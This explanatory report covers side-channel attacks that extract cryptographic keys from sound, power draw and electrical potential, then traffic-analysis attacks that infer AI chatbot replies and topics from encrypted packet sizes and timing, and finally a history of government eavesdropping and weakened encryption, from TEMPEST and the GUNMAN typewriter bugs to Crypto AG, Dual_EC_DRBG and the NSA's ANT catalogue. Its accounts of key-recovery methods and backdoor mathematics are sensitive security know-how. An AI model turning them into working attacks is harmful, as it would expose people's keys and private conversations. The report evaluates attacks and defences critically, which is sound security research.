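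They attacked GnuPG, a widely used email encryption program, and narrowed down the secret prime q with chosen messages, as in the earlier power attack on RSA. Each ciphertext consists of the bits already known, then a 0, then 1s in all the remaining places. Suppose q were only four bits long, 1101 (13 in decimal), and the attacker knew the first 1. The ciphertext would be 1011 (11 in decimal). This is smaller than q, so the second bit must be 1. The next ciphertext would be 1101, which is not smaller than q, so the third bit is 0.

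The attacker hears which case applies because of two features of GnuPG:

1. GnuPG first reduces the number modulo q. A number smaller than q keeps its long run of 1s, while a larger one turns into something that looks random.
2. GnuPG multiplies large numbers by splitting them in half and subtracting one half from the other. Two halves full of 1s cancel to leave mostly zeros, and GnuPG skips the work for words that are zero.

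Each decryption repeats this difference about 129,000 times, so the change in sound lasts for hundreds of milliseconds. The attacker needs only the top 1,024 bits of q and can calculate the rest with a known mathematical method.

Genkin and colleagues extracted a 4096-bit key in about an hour in a typical office. A phone worked from 30 centimetres if it pointed at the laptop's fan vent, and a briefcase-sized kit worked from 1 metre. A parabolic reflector extended the range to 4 metres with automatic signal processing, and to 10 metres with a person helping. Older laptops tended to leak more through sound. The attack also requires the laptop to decrypt ciphertexts the attacker has chosen. At the time, a popular email plug-in decrypted every message on arrival if it had the passphrase in memory, so an attacker could send the ciphertexts by email. This would take more than a thousand emails,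 at one bit per message.

Metal shielding with ventilation holes blocks radio emissions but lets nearly all sound through. A sheet of cork or thick cloth severely muffled the signal, but covering a computer's vents with cork is not very practical, so GnuPG's developers changed the software to randomise each ciphertext, much as Kocher had proposed. This prevents key extraction, but a listener can still tell which of several keys a computer is using, which might be informative if, for example, an embassy rarely uses one of them. Genkin, Shamir and Tromer carried out a similar attack by measuring the electric potential of the laptop's case, which a suitably equipped attacker can do by touching the case or through the ground wire at the far end of a network cable.

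### A signing key over an internet call

All the attacks described so far need either precise timings or equipment near the target. In 2022, Genkin, Nissan and colleagues used the microphone already inside the victim's laptop (*Lend Me Your Ear*). The circuits that regulate the processor's power give off electromagnetic signals, which the nearby microphone circuitry picks up along with sound. An electromagnetic probe detected the same signal, but a separate microphone beside the laptop did not. The leak appeared on six laptop models and survived the audio compression of Skype, Zoom, Google Meet, Discord and Mumble, so the other person on a call can record it from anywhere.

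The target was a key for ECDSA, a common signature method. For each signature the signer uses a fresh secret number k, and the published values satisfy

s = (z + r × d) / k (mod n)

where d is the signing key and everything except d and k is public. Anyone who learns k can solve for d. It is also enough to know a few bits of k in many different signatures, because a technique called lattice reduction can combine them. In the software library that Genkin and colleagues attacked, a k that began with several zeros made signing slightly faster.

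One recording was too noisy to show this. But the library derived k from the message, a rule meant to protect against faulty random numbers, so signing the same message again used the same k, and the attacker could average recordings of repeated signatures. Genkin and colleagues had the laptop sign 20,000 messages 91 times each and picked the 115 with the shortest average times. Nearly all of these had a k with at least six leading zeros. They then ran the lattice calculation on random selections of 103 messages, which gave roughly 618 known bits, a little more than the 521 in the key. The calculation took 20 minutes and cost less than a dollar.

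Collecting the data was much harder. At about one signature a second, 1.82 million signatures take three weeks, during which the victim has to stay on the call and sign whatever the attacker asks for. The call used Mumble at its highest audio quality. The result proves that physical side channels can work at a distance, but the attack seems impractical against a real person's key. Extracting other secrets took far less data. Using about 40 seconds of call audio, a neural network could identify with 96% accuracy which of 14 news websites the victim had open, although it had trained on recordings from the same laptop.

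### The dispute over Kyber

Kyber is a post-quantum method for two parties to agree on a shared key. NIST chose it after a six-year competition and later standardised it as ML-KEM. In early 2023, Dubrova, Ngo and Gärtner used deep learning to recover shared keys from a masked implementation of Kyber, and a news headline said AI had helped "crack" the algorithm. In Cloudflare's reply, Batina, Picek and Westerbaan argued that the attack had broken one implementation, not the method itself.

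When a device receives a Kyber ciphertext, it extracts a 256-bit secret, encrypts that secret again and checks that the result matches the ciphertext. During the second encryption it goes through the secret bit by bit. The attacked program split the secret into as many as six random shares, but it turned every 1 bit in a share into a word of sixteen 1s and every 0 bit into a word of sixteen 0s. The chip draws slightly more power for the word of 1s, and a neural network can learn to recognise the difference.

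| Shares | Power traces of the decryption | Shared keys recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.12% |
| 2 | 4 | 78% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 20 | 87% |

The multiple traces came from altered versions of one ciphertext, which moved the secret's bits into positions where they leaked more.

The reply is clearly right about the mathematics. The experiment does not help someone who has only the ciphertext and the public key, and other implementations of the same method need not leak in this way. Researchers had described the weak coding pattern in 2016 and warned in 2020 that it endangered masked versions of Kyber. The conditions also favoured the attackers. They trained on 150,000 traces from decryptions with one key pair, divided equally between versions with different numbers of shares, and a real product would be unlikely to let an attacker choose the number of shares. Most connections use a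 Kyber key pair only once, so an eavesdropper would usually get a single trace, which makes the 0.12% figure the most relevant. Some uses, such as authentication, keep the same key pair for longer.

An attack with 20 traces defeated even six-share masking, as the theory of masking predicts for a chip with little noise. Faster processors are harder to measure. Batina and colleagues say that even simple power attacks on 1 GHz embedded chips need tens of thousands of traces and an expensive oscilloscope close to the processor.

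Attackers first built statistical profiles of a practice device in 2002, years before they began to use machine learning around 2010 and deep learning in 2016. Neural networks extract more information from each trace, including on masked devices. In 2023, tuning them could take weeks on powerful computers, but AI agents have since become much better at this kind of work.

The access these attacks need varies at least as much as the number of measurements:

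| Attack | Access | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kocher, RSA-type exponent on a PC | Precise timings for known inputs | 250 | Right guess preferred in 88.5% of trials |
| Kocher and colleagues, DES on a smart card | Resistor in the power line | 1,000, or under 15 with an improved method | Full key |
| Genkin and colleagues, RSA on a laptop | Microphone within 10 m, chosen ciphertexts | About an hour of sound | Full key |
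| *Lend Me Your Ear*, ECDSA on a laptop | A call, and signatures on request | 1.82 million | Full key |
| Dubrova and colleagues, six-share Kyber on a test board | Power probe, 150,000 training traces | 20 | 87% of shared keys |

### Constant-time code as a defence

Constant-time code is the standard defence against timing attacks. The program does the same operations in the same order whatever the key is, as in the version of square-and-multiply that multiplies at every bit. According to Cloudflare, such measures prevent practically all timing attacks over a network. Constant-time code is one of the most effective defences against any side channel because it removes the timing variation that other measures only hide. It also slows the program, because every operation has to take as long as the slowest one.

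It is hard to write code that runs in a fixed time. Kocher warned in 1996 that always doing the optional multiplication is not enough, because the time taken by the squarings and later steps still depends on the data. He also listed causes of timing variation that the programmer may never see, including memory caches, processor instructions that don't run in a fixed time, and compiler optimisations.

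A compiler translates the programmer's source code into machine instructions, and it only has to preserve the program's output. Suppose the source code says

result = bit × new value + (1 − bit) × old value

This source code has no branch that depends on the secret bit. But the compiler may detect that the line means "use the new value if the bit is 1, otherwise keep the old one", and produce a branch that skips the unused work. The program then gives the same answers but leaks the bit through its timing. Another compiler, or a later version of the same one, might not do this. Reviewing the source code is therefore not enough, and someone has to check the compiled program, preferably by timing it on the hardware that will run it.

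Programmers can undo the protection too. The library in *Lend Me Your Ear* always performed both operations for every bit and used a constant-time swap to choose between them. But to save time, it first removed leading zeros from the secret number, so the number of steps depended on the secret. Genkin and colleagues' attack relied entirely on this optimisation, and they credit earlier research, called Minerva, with noticing it.

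A fix for one side channel can make another worse. GnuPG had recently begun doing the multiplication at every bit, in response to an attack that exploited a different leak. According to Genkin, Shamir and Tromer, this helped their attack because it doubled the number of multiplications and replaced an irregular rhythm with a steady one, which was easier to record.

Constant-time code doesn't stop power analysis, and in rare cases a power leak can become a timing leak. Processors slow down when they draw too much power, and an attack called Hertzbleed used this to extract secrets remotely by timing alone. A program's running time can therefore depend on a secret even if the instructions it executes don't. Cloudflare says the attack requires an unusual combination of conditions.

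### Keystrokes and searches in encrypted traffic

An eavesdropper on a network can't usually measure a chip's power draw, but can see how large each encrypted packet is and when it arrives. TLS, which protects nearly all web traffic, generally keeps the size of the data:

size of ciphertext = size of plaintext + a constant

The game that defines secure encryption doesn't test whether length or timing is hidden.

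SSH, a program for working on distant computers, has a related problem. In an interactive session, it normally sends each keypress immediately, in its own packet. The contents are unreadable, but the gaps between packets match the gaps between keypresses. These gaps depend on which keys the user presses, since two letters typed with different hands tend to follow each other faster than two typed with the same finger. *Timing Analysis of Keystrokes and Timing Attacks on SSH* (Song, Wagner and Tian, 2001) described an attack based on these gaps. Unlike acoustic attacks on keyboards, it needs no microphone and works from anywhere along the connection.

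Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, describe several later attacks of the same kind. One subtracts the fixed overhead from the size of a login packet to find the length of the password. Another, from 2019, exploits search engine autocomplete, which sends a packet for every letter typed. It recovered queries of 7 to 12 words with about four characters in ten wrong, which was often still accurate enough to guess what somebody was looking for.

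### Reading the replies of AI assistants

AI chatbots write one token at a time, where a token is a short word or part of a longer one, and most services send the text as they produce it. In 2024, many services sent the whole reply so far each time they added a token. An eavesdropper could therefore find the length of each token by subtraction:

length of token i = size of message i − size of message i−1

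Suppose a chatbot's reply contains "meet at six". If the encrypted messages grow from 100 bytes to 105, 108 and 112, the new tokens have 5, 3 and 4 characters, counting the space before each word. "Come by ten" and many other phrases have the same pattern. Weiss and colleagues give an example of a sentence missing a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun, which can be completed grammatically in nearly 800,000 ways.

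Researchers trained a language model to translate lists of token lengths into text. This was easier because chatbots open many replies with stock phrases. The model first reconstructed the opening sentence or so of a reply, then used each reconstructed part as context for the next. It was trained on about half a million publicly available conversations with GPT-4. A version trained on general web text identified only 5% of topics.

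| Part of the reply | Topic recovered | Very close in meaning | Every character right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening segment | 54.5% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Whole reply | 38.0% | 5.5% | 0.3% |

The headline figures from Weiss and colleagues, 29% of responses reconstructed and 55% with their topic inferred, apply only to opening segments. Later papers often omit this detail. For example, *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports 27% and 53% as shares of responses. The test for recovering a topic was also lenient. A reconstruction about foods that help with weight loss and inflammation counted as a success, although the real sentence was about mental focus and productivity. On traffic captured from OpenAI and Microsoft services, the success rate for opening segments ranged from 18% to 53% and was lowest where the service sent tokens in pairs.

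### Whisper Leak

An eavesdropper, such as a government, may want to know only who is asking about a forbidden subject, and may not need the text to find out. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested this for Microsoft on 28 commercial language models. They asked each model 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, repeated each question 100 times, and mixed in more than 11,000 unrelated questions from Quora. Classifiers then learned to pick out the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing, including on services that send several tokens together.

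For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure of how well it caught the target conversations while avoiding false alarms. Guessing would score about 50%. The best scores were 82–84% for Google's Gemini models and 71–78% for Amazon's Nova models.

These scores come from data in which nearly half the conversations were about the target topic. In a real network almost none would be, and false alarms then matter much more. If one conversation in about 10,000 is on the topic, the share of alarms that are correct is

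precision = recall / (recall + 10,000 × false-positive rate)

where recall is the share of target conversations that the attacker catches. McDonald and Bar Or project that for 17 models an attacker could catch 5–20% of the target conversations with 100% precision.

The projection seems to rest on about 2,300 background conversations per test. A single false alarm among them would give a precision of 10.5% at 50% recall, the figure McDonald and Bar Or report for four of the models. At 20% recall, one false alarm would cut the precision from 100% to less than 5%. The experiment is too small to show which of those two figures is closer to the truth, and McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. It also covered only one topic, and few of the Quora questions are likely to have resembled it. A classifier might do worse at separating money laundering from a closer topic such as tax evasion.

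Other factors favour the attacker. Accuracy kept rising as the classifiers got more training data, and an internet provider could collect far more than two researchers did. A provider can also watch the same customer for months. If a classifier catches 20% of conversations on a topic, someone who has ten of them has an 89% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.8^10), assuming detections are independent.

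### What providers changed

The obvious defence is to hide the sizes. After the 2024 attack, Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies, began adding random text of varying length to each message. McDonald and Bar Or told the affected providers about their own attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixes in place by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Some other providers declined to act, and several did not reply. All the results above predate these fixes.

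| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Somewhat more data |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Less smooth replies |
| Injecting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The improvement looks small partly because the table shows GPT-4o mini, which the defences protected less than other models. For most other models, grouping five tokens removed the majority of the risk. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably makes the attack impractical with current methods. That is plausible, because a classifier that scores 93% on balanced data may produce mostly false alarms in real traffic. But padding hides only the packets' sizes, so an eavesdropper can still observe their timing.

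*NetEcho* (2025) examined the defences in seven deployments and found that all seven still leaked. It used a language model to reconstruct both sides of a conversation step by step, with an average success rate of 95%. As with the lenient topic test of Weiss and colleagues, this rate depends on how closely a reconstruction must match the original to count as a success, so it does not mean that 95% of the words were right.

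Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten small open models on their own server. They could tell from sizes and timing alone which model was answering with 97.7% accuracy, and which of six kinds of request the user had made with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. They used only ten different prompts for each kind of request, so the 76.7% figure may not hold for the variety of questions people really ask. They also recorded teams of AI agents working together and identified which of ten kinds of task the teams were doing with up to 90.7% accuracy. The traffic of a single agent was enough to detect the task. This matters for companies that give agents confidential work, because an agent may exchange many messages with a model during one task, which gives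 an eavesdropper more to analyse.

All these attacks require a position on the network path, such as an employer, an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi has. *Detecting Shadow AI*, which is about finding unauthorised AI agents inside companies, points out that an observer also has to train separate classifiers for each agent and provider, and gets only a probable answer. Other leaks don't require watching the network. McDonald and Bar Or describe an attack on services that store recent prompts to save work. Another customer can submit a guess, and an unusually quick reply suggests that somebody else recently sent the same text.

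A provider could stop the token-length attack by sending each reply in one piece, as Weiss and colleagues suggest, but users would have to wait for the whole reply. An eavesdropper would still see how long the reply was and how long it took, which is sometimes informative too. In a 2024 study, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie used the total time to infer which language a model was translating into, because the same text needs more tokens in some languages than in others.

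## Government documents from declassified histories to the Snowden files

Governments knew that equipment leaks secrets through radio and sound decades before university researchers published on the subject. The evidence for how they used that knowledge comes from declassified histories, memoirs and leaked documents.

### A wartime cipher machine

During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy protected their main teleprinter links with one-time tapes, which are one-time pads punched into paper tape. A Bell Telephone device called the 131-B2 mixer combined each message with its tape. Friedman (1972), in *TEMPEST*, reports that a Bell researcher noticed by accident that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike whenever the mixer advanced a step. He could read the unencrypted message from the spikes. Shannon's proof that the one-time pad is secure does not cover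 such leaks.

Friedman wrote the article for an internal journal of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency. The NSA later released it with parts blacked out, and Schneier (2009) drew wider attention to it in *The Discovery of TEMPEST*.

The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit the spikes outside a laboratory, so Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet (24 metres) from an Army cipher centre. They recorded signals for about an hour and had about 75% of the plaintext three or four hours later. Bell then built a shielded and filtered mixer, but it tended to overheat and was hard to maintain, and the Army would have had to recall every machine. The Signal Corps rejected it and told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across around their communications centres. The zone had a radius of only about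 50 feet, so an eavesdropper 80 feet away, as Bell's engineers had been, would have been outside it.

The problem was then apparently forgotten until 1951, when the CIA read plaintext from the same mixer a quarter of a mile (400 metres) along its signal line. New rules required stations to control 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teleprinters at once to confuse listeners, or get a waiver. Friedman admits that the 200 feet was arbitrary, chosen because it was the largest zone most stations could control, not because interception was impossible beyond it.

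When the NSA tested its other cipher machines, all of them radiated. Engineers tried to fix one teleprinter by making its relays operate together, so that each character produced one spike instead of five. But the size of the spike still varied with the character, and analysts could read it quickly. Ordinary microphones, probably planted to record conversations, could also pick up the sound of the machines well enough for an attack. A sheet of paper between a keyboard and a microphone usually spoiled the recording, but soundproofing tiles made the attack easier from inside the room because they reduced echoes.

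Friedman's evidence that other countries were exploiting these leaks is suggestive. In 1962, an officer in Japan found a hidden antenna on a hospital across the street from a US cipher centre, and it had disappeared by the next day. In 1964, searchers at the US embassy in Moscow found more than 40 microphones and a metal grid buried in the ceiling above the communications area. Neither discovery proves that anyone read encrypted traffic. Historians working from archives have since concluded that the Soviet Union used sound and radio emissions from a British cipher machine, Rockex, to read encrypted messages from Britain's Moscow embassy. According to Aldrich, a historian of British intelligence, the problem of such leaks prompted Britain to set up an agency solely for communications security, which later became part of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency.

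### Listening to the Egyptian and French embassies

In 1956, Britain's security service MI5 used recorded sound to work out the settings of Egyptian cipher machines. The operation was codenamed ENGULF, according to *Peter Wright*, Crypto Museum's online biography of the MI5 scientist involved. Wright's memoir, *Spycatcher*, describes a microphone near the machine in Egypt's London embassy. A clerk reset the machine's wheels each morning, and the clicks revealed some of their positions, which left GCHQ fewer possibilities to search.

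The machines came from the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin. The six wheels of the M-209, an earlier Hagelin model, had 26, 25, 23, 21, 19 and 17 positions, which gave 101,405,850 combinations. Someone who heard the positions of the first three would have had only 21 × 19 × 17 = 6,783 left to try. The machine had other secret settings, so the sound alone would not have been enough to read a message.

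From 1960 to 1963, in an operation called STOCKADE, MI5 and GCHQ read cipher traffic to and from the French embassy in London by exploiting emanations from its cipher machine's cables. This is among the clearest known cases of a side channel giving continuing access to a real target's messages. Wright's recollections call for some caution, though. He wrote that the Americans had not understood a Soviet bug he examined in the 1950s, but FBI files released in 2014 and 2015 show that they had. Crypto Museum thinks the Americans probably kept this from him.

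### GUNMAN

In 1983 a friendly government warned the United States that it had found an advanced Soviet bug in equipment at its own embassy. President Reagan approved a plan, codenamed GUNMAN, to replace the electronic equipment in the US embassy in Moscow and examine the old equipment in America. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the NSA, describes how staff brought back about 11 tons of equipment and X-rayed it piece by piece. Many expected to find the bug in a cipher machine. On 23 July 1984, a technician noticed an extra coil in the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter.

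Searchers eventually found implants in 16 typewriters, 13 in Moscow and three in the Leningrad consulate. A Selectric prints by turning and tilting a ball covered in characters, and each character needs a particular combination of movements from a set of metal arms. The implant recorded these movements:

1. Soviet technicians replaced six of the arms with non-magnetic copies that had a strong magnet in the tip.
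2. Sensors hidden inside a metal support bar detected the magnets moving as the typist pressed a key.
3. Circuits in the bar reduced each movement to a four-bit number and stored up to eight numbers.
4. When the store was full, a transmitter sent them to a listening post in a short radio burst.

Four bits allow only 16 values, fewer than the letters of the alphabet, so some characters must have shared a value. The implant also missed spaces and hyphens, because typing them did not move the ball. NSA analysts used probability to work out how the Soviets had probably recovered the text, and later researchers used similar methods to recover text from the sound of keyboards. The implant was an endpoint attack that captured documents before anybody encrypted them, so better cipher machines would not have protected them. In 1985 *Discover* magazine guessed that a microphone had timed the ball's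 rotation, which would have been a side-channel attack.

The implants went undetected for about eight years. They transmitted in bursts too short for the inspectors' old equipment to recognise, and in the same frequency band as Soviet television stations. Their operators could also switch them off remotely during an inspection. In 1978 a technician X-rayed some typewriters for implants, but he looked only at the parts connected to the power supply, and the implants then ran on batteries. Inspectors also found an unexplained antenna in the embassy's chimney that year.

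What the Soviets learned is much less certain. The State Department routinely destroyed records every two years, so the FBI could not establish who had used the bugged typewriters. Soviet intelligence most likely installed the implants while customs officials had the typewriters, which would make GUNMAN an early example of interdiction. The Soviets guarded their own secrets against similar risks by not letting staff type classified documents on electric typewriters.

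### Crypto AG

Hagelin's Swiss company, Crypto AG, sold cipher equipment to the governments of more than 120 countries over several decades. Citing internal CIA and West German intelligence histories, the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported in 2020 that the two services had secretly bought the company in 1970 for $5.75 million. The Germans left in 1993, and the CIA kept control until 2018.

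The NSA helped to design the weakened machines. Flaws in their algorithms let the agency break a message in seconds when it might otherwise have taken months. The output still looked random and did not include the keys, which a customer might have noticed. Crypto AG also made secure versions for selected customers. According to the *Post*, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded in the 1980s came from the weakened machines.

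This is an unusually strong record of success, although it rests largely on histories written by the intelligence services that ran the operation. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later confirmed that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the arrangement since 1993. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, so the CIA had to find other ways to read their messages.

### Weakened standards and products after 2013

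Snowden gave journalists a large collection of classified NSA documents in 2013. On 5 September the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and ProPublica published joint reports on BULLRUN, the NSA's programme for defeating encryption, and EDGEHILL, its British counterpart. Schneier, who had read hundreds of the documents while working with the *Guardian*, concluded in *The NSA Is Breaking Most Encryption on the Internet* (2013) that the agency broke encryption "primarily by cheating, not by mathematics".

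Part of this effort was the Sigint Enabling Project, which had a 2013 budget of $254.9 million. Its stated aims included inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption products and influencing the standards for them. Schneier's *How to Remain Secure Against the NSA* lists methods such as making a random number generator less random or secretly leaking the key. If anyone finds the flaw, the company can call it a mistake.

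A company can make its encryption much easier for an intelligence agency to break with a small change to its product. In the 1990s, the export version of Lotus Notes, an email and office program, encrypted messages with 64-bit keys but attached 24 bits of each key in a form that only the NSA could read. The NSA then had to search 2^40 keys, while everyone else had to search 2^64, about 17 million times as many. Lotus had announced the arrangement, but some foreign governments that used the program did not know about it.

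#### Dual_EC_DRBG

The best-documented weakened standard is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST published in 2006. Anyone who can predict such a generator's output can work out the keys made from it. The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Points on the curve can be added together, and s × P means P added to itself s times. Finding s from P and s × P is infeasible for well-chosen curves. If s is the secret internal state and x(…) means the first coordinate of a point, then the generator computes

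output = x(s × Q), with the first 16 bits removed

next state = x(s × P)

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = d × Q. An attacker who knows d and sees some output can try all 65,536 values of the missing bits to find the point s × Q. Multiplying by d gives

d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

The first coordinate of that point is the next state, so the attacker can predict everything the generator produces from then on. The attacker checks the 65,536 attempts against the following output to find the right one. Finding d is infeasible for anyone who doesn't already know it.

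Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, then at Microsoft, showed in 2007 that someone could hold a secret number, d, that would let them predict the output of the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, but they did not claim that anybody did. When a reader asked in September 2013 which standard the NSA had influenced, Bruce Schneier guessed that it was Dual_EC_DRBG. Days later, the *New York Times* reported that internal NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had written it. NIST advised people to stop using the generator and withdrew it in 2014. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to use it in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened anything. In 2015 the NSA's research director called the agency's continued support for the generator after 2007 regrettable, but did not confirm that the generator was a backdoor.

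Because d is not public, nobody outside the agency can prove that the agency knows it. But the mathematics allows a backdoor, the agency never explained how it chose the points, and it paid for the generator's adoption, so a deliberate backdoor is by far the most likely explanation. The design is also risky for its creator, because someone else can replace Q with their own point, as happened in Juniper firewalls.

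### Remote implants

The NSA's hacking unit in this period was Tailored Access Operations (TAO). Schneier wrote that TAO had tools for every common operating system and that "if the NSA wants in to your computer, it's in". TAO broke into computers to steal long-term keys, which let the agency decrypt traffic it collected elsewhere.

In August 2013, the *Washington Post* published secret intelligence budget figures for GENIE, a $652 million project to place implants in foreign computers, routers and firewalls. In December 2014, *Der Spiegel* published figures on the NSA's decryption of traffic from virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted tunnels that many organisations use to connect their offices and staff. The table separates plans from results, which news reports often mixed.

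| Programme | Figure | Plan or result |
|---|---|---|
| GENIE | 21,252 implants in 2008 | Result |
| GENIE | 68,975 implants in 2011, of which staff made full use of 8,448 | Result |
| GENIE | At least 85,000 implants by the end of 2013 | Projection |
| TURBINE, a system to automate control of implants | Potentially millions of implants | Intended capacity |
| NSA attacks on VPNs | 1,000 decryption requests an hour in late 2009 | Result, but counts requests, not successes |
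| NSA attacks on VPNs | 100,000 requests an hour by the end of 2011, with at least a fifth fully processed | Plan |
| EDGEHILL | 30 VPNs by 2010 | Result or aim, depending on the newspaper |
| EDGEHILL | 300 VPNs by 2015 | Goal |

The *Guardian* and the *New York Times* worked together on the story but described the 30 VPNs differently. The *Guardian* described 30 types of VPN that GCHQ initially aimed to decode, while the *New York Times* described 30 targets whose traffic it was already unscrambling. The difference matters because a technique against one type of VPN could expose many organisations, whereas a target might be only one. No published figure shows how many implants produced useful intelligence.

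### Interdiction and help from companies

An agency can also tamper with equipment before the target receives it. *No Place to Hide*, a 2014 book by the journalist Glenn Greenwald, includes a photograph of NSA staff opening intercepted packages and a document that describes them installing beacons and sending the packages on. Later that year The Intercept, a news site that Greenwald co-founded, published a 2012 guide to an NSA field programme called TAREX. The programme's duties included modifying equipment in a target's supply chain, and it had staff in China, Germany and South Korea. The guide does not show how many products TAREX altered.

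The same report included a 2004 briefing, marked as a draft, on the NSA's most sensitive programmes. According to the briefing, which did not name any companies, US companies modified encryption products so that the agency could exploit them, and foreign companies also helped to make products exploitable. The briefing also mentioned NSA personnel "under cover" in connection with commercial companies, but The Intercept could not tell whether they worked for the companies or only visited under false pretences. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, thought it unlikely that the NSA would place secret agents inside US companies without a senior executive's knowledge, but he assumed that US agencies did so abroad.

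### The ANT catalogue

In December 2013 *Der Spiegel* published an internal catalogue of surveillance tools from ANT, a department that supplied TAO. Crypto Museum's *NSA*, an online guide to the catalogue, describes the source as unknown and probably not Snowden, though people often attribute it to him. The journalist James Bamford made the same argument in 2016. The product sheets in the NSA's *ANT Product Data* (2008) carry dates from June 2008 to April 2009. Some listings date the catalogue to January 2007, apparently because that date appears in the classification notice on many pages.

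RAGEMASTER, the reflector for VGA cables, usually sat inside the bulge that suppresses interference on the cable. It tapped only the wire carrying the red part of the picture, which the NSA had found gave the clearest result. An operator nearby used a radar transmitter to supply the radio wave. The sheet lists the cost of a reflector as $30 and uses the term "RF flooding" for the process. Friedman's 1972 article had a section headed "Flooding", but censors removed all the text under that heading.

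The radar unit, CTX4000, produced up to 2 watts, or up to 1,000 watts with an external amplifier. The amplified output is 100 times the most that Yan and colleagues used in their laboratory attack with injected radio waves, but by their model it would only about triple the range. Another device, NIGHTWATCH, reconstructed the picture and could average up to 65,536 frames. At 60 frames a second, the picture would have to stay unchanged for 18 minutes to average that many.

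COTTONMOUTH-I hid a radio and a small computer inside a USB plug. Once someone plugged it into a computer, an operator could load software and retrieve data by radio, even if the computer was air-gapped, meaning kept off every network for security. Fifty units cost $1,015,000, or $20,300 each. A related design, COTTONMOUTH-II, still needed work before anyone could use it.

| Item | What it did | Status on its sheet |
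|---|---|---|
| RAGEMASTER | Reflected a screen's picture from its cable | Operational |
| SURLYSPAWN | Reflected keystrokes from a keyboard's data line | Signal processing unfinished |
| COTTONMOUTH-I | Gave radio access through a USB plug | Due in January 2009 |
| IRATEMONK | Hid in a hard drive's built-in software and reinstalled other implants | Released and deployed |
| JETPLOW | Kept an implant running on Cisco firewalls | Widely deployed |
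| DROPOUTJEEP | Took texts, contacts, location and sound from an iPhone | In development, and at first needed physical access |
| GOPHERSET | Sent a phone's texts and contacts from its SIM card | Released but not deployed |

Reports that treated the whole catalogue as a list of working attacks were therefore wrong about several items. DROPOUTJEEP is weak evidence that the NSA could break into any iPhone in 2008. The sheets for firewall implants do record real deployments, but not the number of targets. Firewalls are valuable to attack because one may carry a whole organisation's traffic, and many also encrypt and decrypt its VPN connections.

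### Whether the NSA could break strong encryption

In an online discussion in June 2013, Snowden said that encryption works if the system is strong and properly implemented, but that endpoint security is "so terrifically weak" that the NSA can often get around encryption. The evidence above could be read in a similar way, as showing that the NSA went around encryption because it could not break it.

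The documents give some direct support to the view that the NSA had no general method of breaking modern ciphers. One that *Der Spiegel* published describes AES-type ciphers as hard to attack and the agency as having "only a handful of in-house techniques" for doing so. Other documents from about 2012 list several privacy tools, including the email encryption program PGP, among the NSA's major problems. The agency would have had little reason to write this if it had such a method.

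The emphasis on access is weaker evidence than it seems that the NSA could not break strong encryption. ANT built implants, so its catalogue would not list codebreaking methods even if the agency had them. Implants can also collect stored files and sound from a room, which decrypted traffic would not provide. Even an agency that could break AES would want them, much as the Soviets wanted typed drafts that might never go through a cipher machine.

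Some documents suggest that the NSA also attacked encryption mathematically. In the 2013 budget, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, referred to investment in "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities". Schneier took this to mean deliberate weakening. That is possible, but the BULLRUN classification guide lists "advanced mathematical techniques" separately from hacking, interdiction and help from industry. The budget for the Sigint Enabling Project also describes making commercial encryption "more tractable" to new cryptanalytic methods. The NSA seems more likely to have combined weakening with mathematics than to have relied on only one of them.

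#### The Logjam explanation

In 2015, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues proposed a mathematical explanation for the VPN decryption in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the paper that introduced an attack called Logjam. Most VPNs agree on keys with a method called Diffie-Hellman. Both sides know a large prime p and a number g. Alice picks a secret a and sends g^a mod p, and Bob picks a secret b and sends g^b mod p. Each can then compute the shared secret

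g^(ab) mod p

An eavesdropper has to work out a or b from the values sent, which is called the discrete logarithm problem. The best known method has a long first stage that depends only on p, and a much shorter second stage for each connection. Millions of servers used the same few primes, so an attacker could do the long stage once for each prime and use the results against every server that used it.

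For a 1024-bit prime, Adrian and colleagues estimated that the first stage would take 45 million years on one processor core. They thought purpose-built hardware costing a few hundred million dollars, an amount within the NSA's budget, could finish it in about a year. Breaking each connection would then take about 30 core-days, or an hour on 720 cores. They estimated that breaking a single common prime would expose connections to about two-thirds of VPN servers.

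The leaked instructions fit this explanation quite well. To decrypt a VPN connection, analysts needed a recording of both directions of the initial exchange and the connection's pre-shared key, a kind of password known to both sides. Stealing this key from a router would not be enough to decrypt recorded traffic, because the session keys also depend on the Diffie-Hellman secret. So the NSA must have had some way to get that secret too.

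However, an attacker who can predict the output of a weakened random number generator can also calculate Alice's secret a, without solving any hard problem, and would need the same recording to do so. An implant in the firewall could supply the session keys directly, but then the analysts would not need the recording. The documents therefore make implants a poor explanation for this system, but they don't show whether the NSA was solving discrete logarithms or predicting random numbers. Adrian and colleagues claimed only that the documents were consistent with their explanation.

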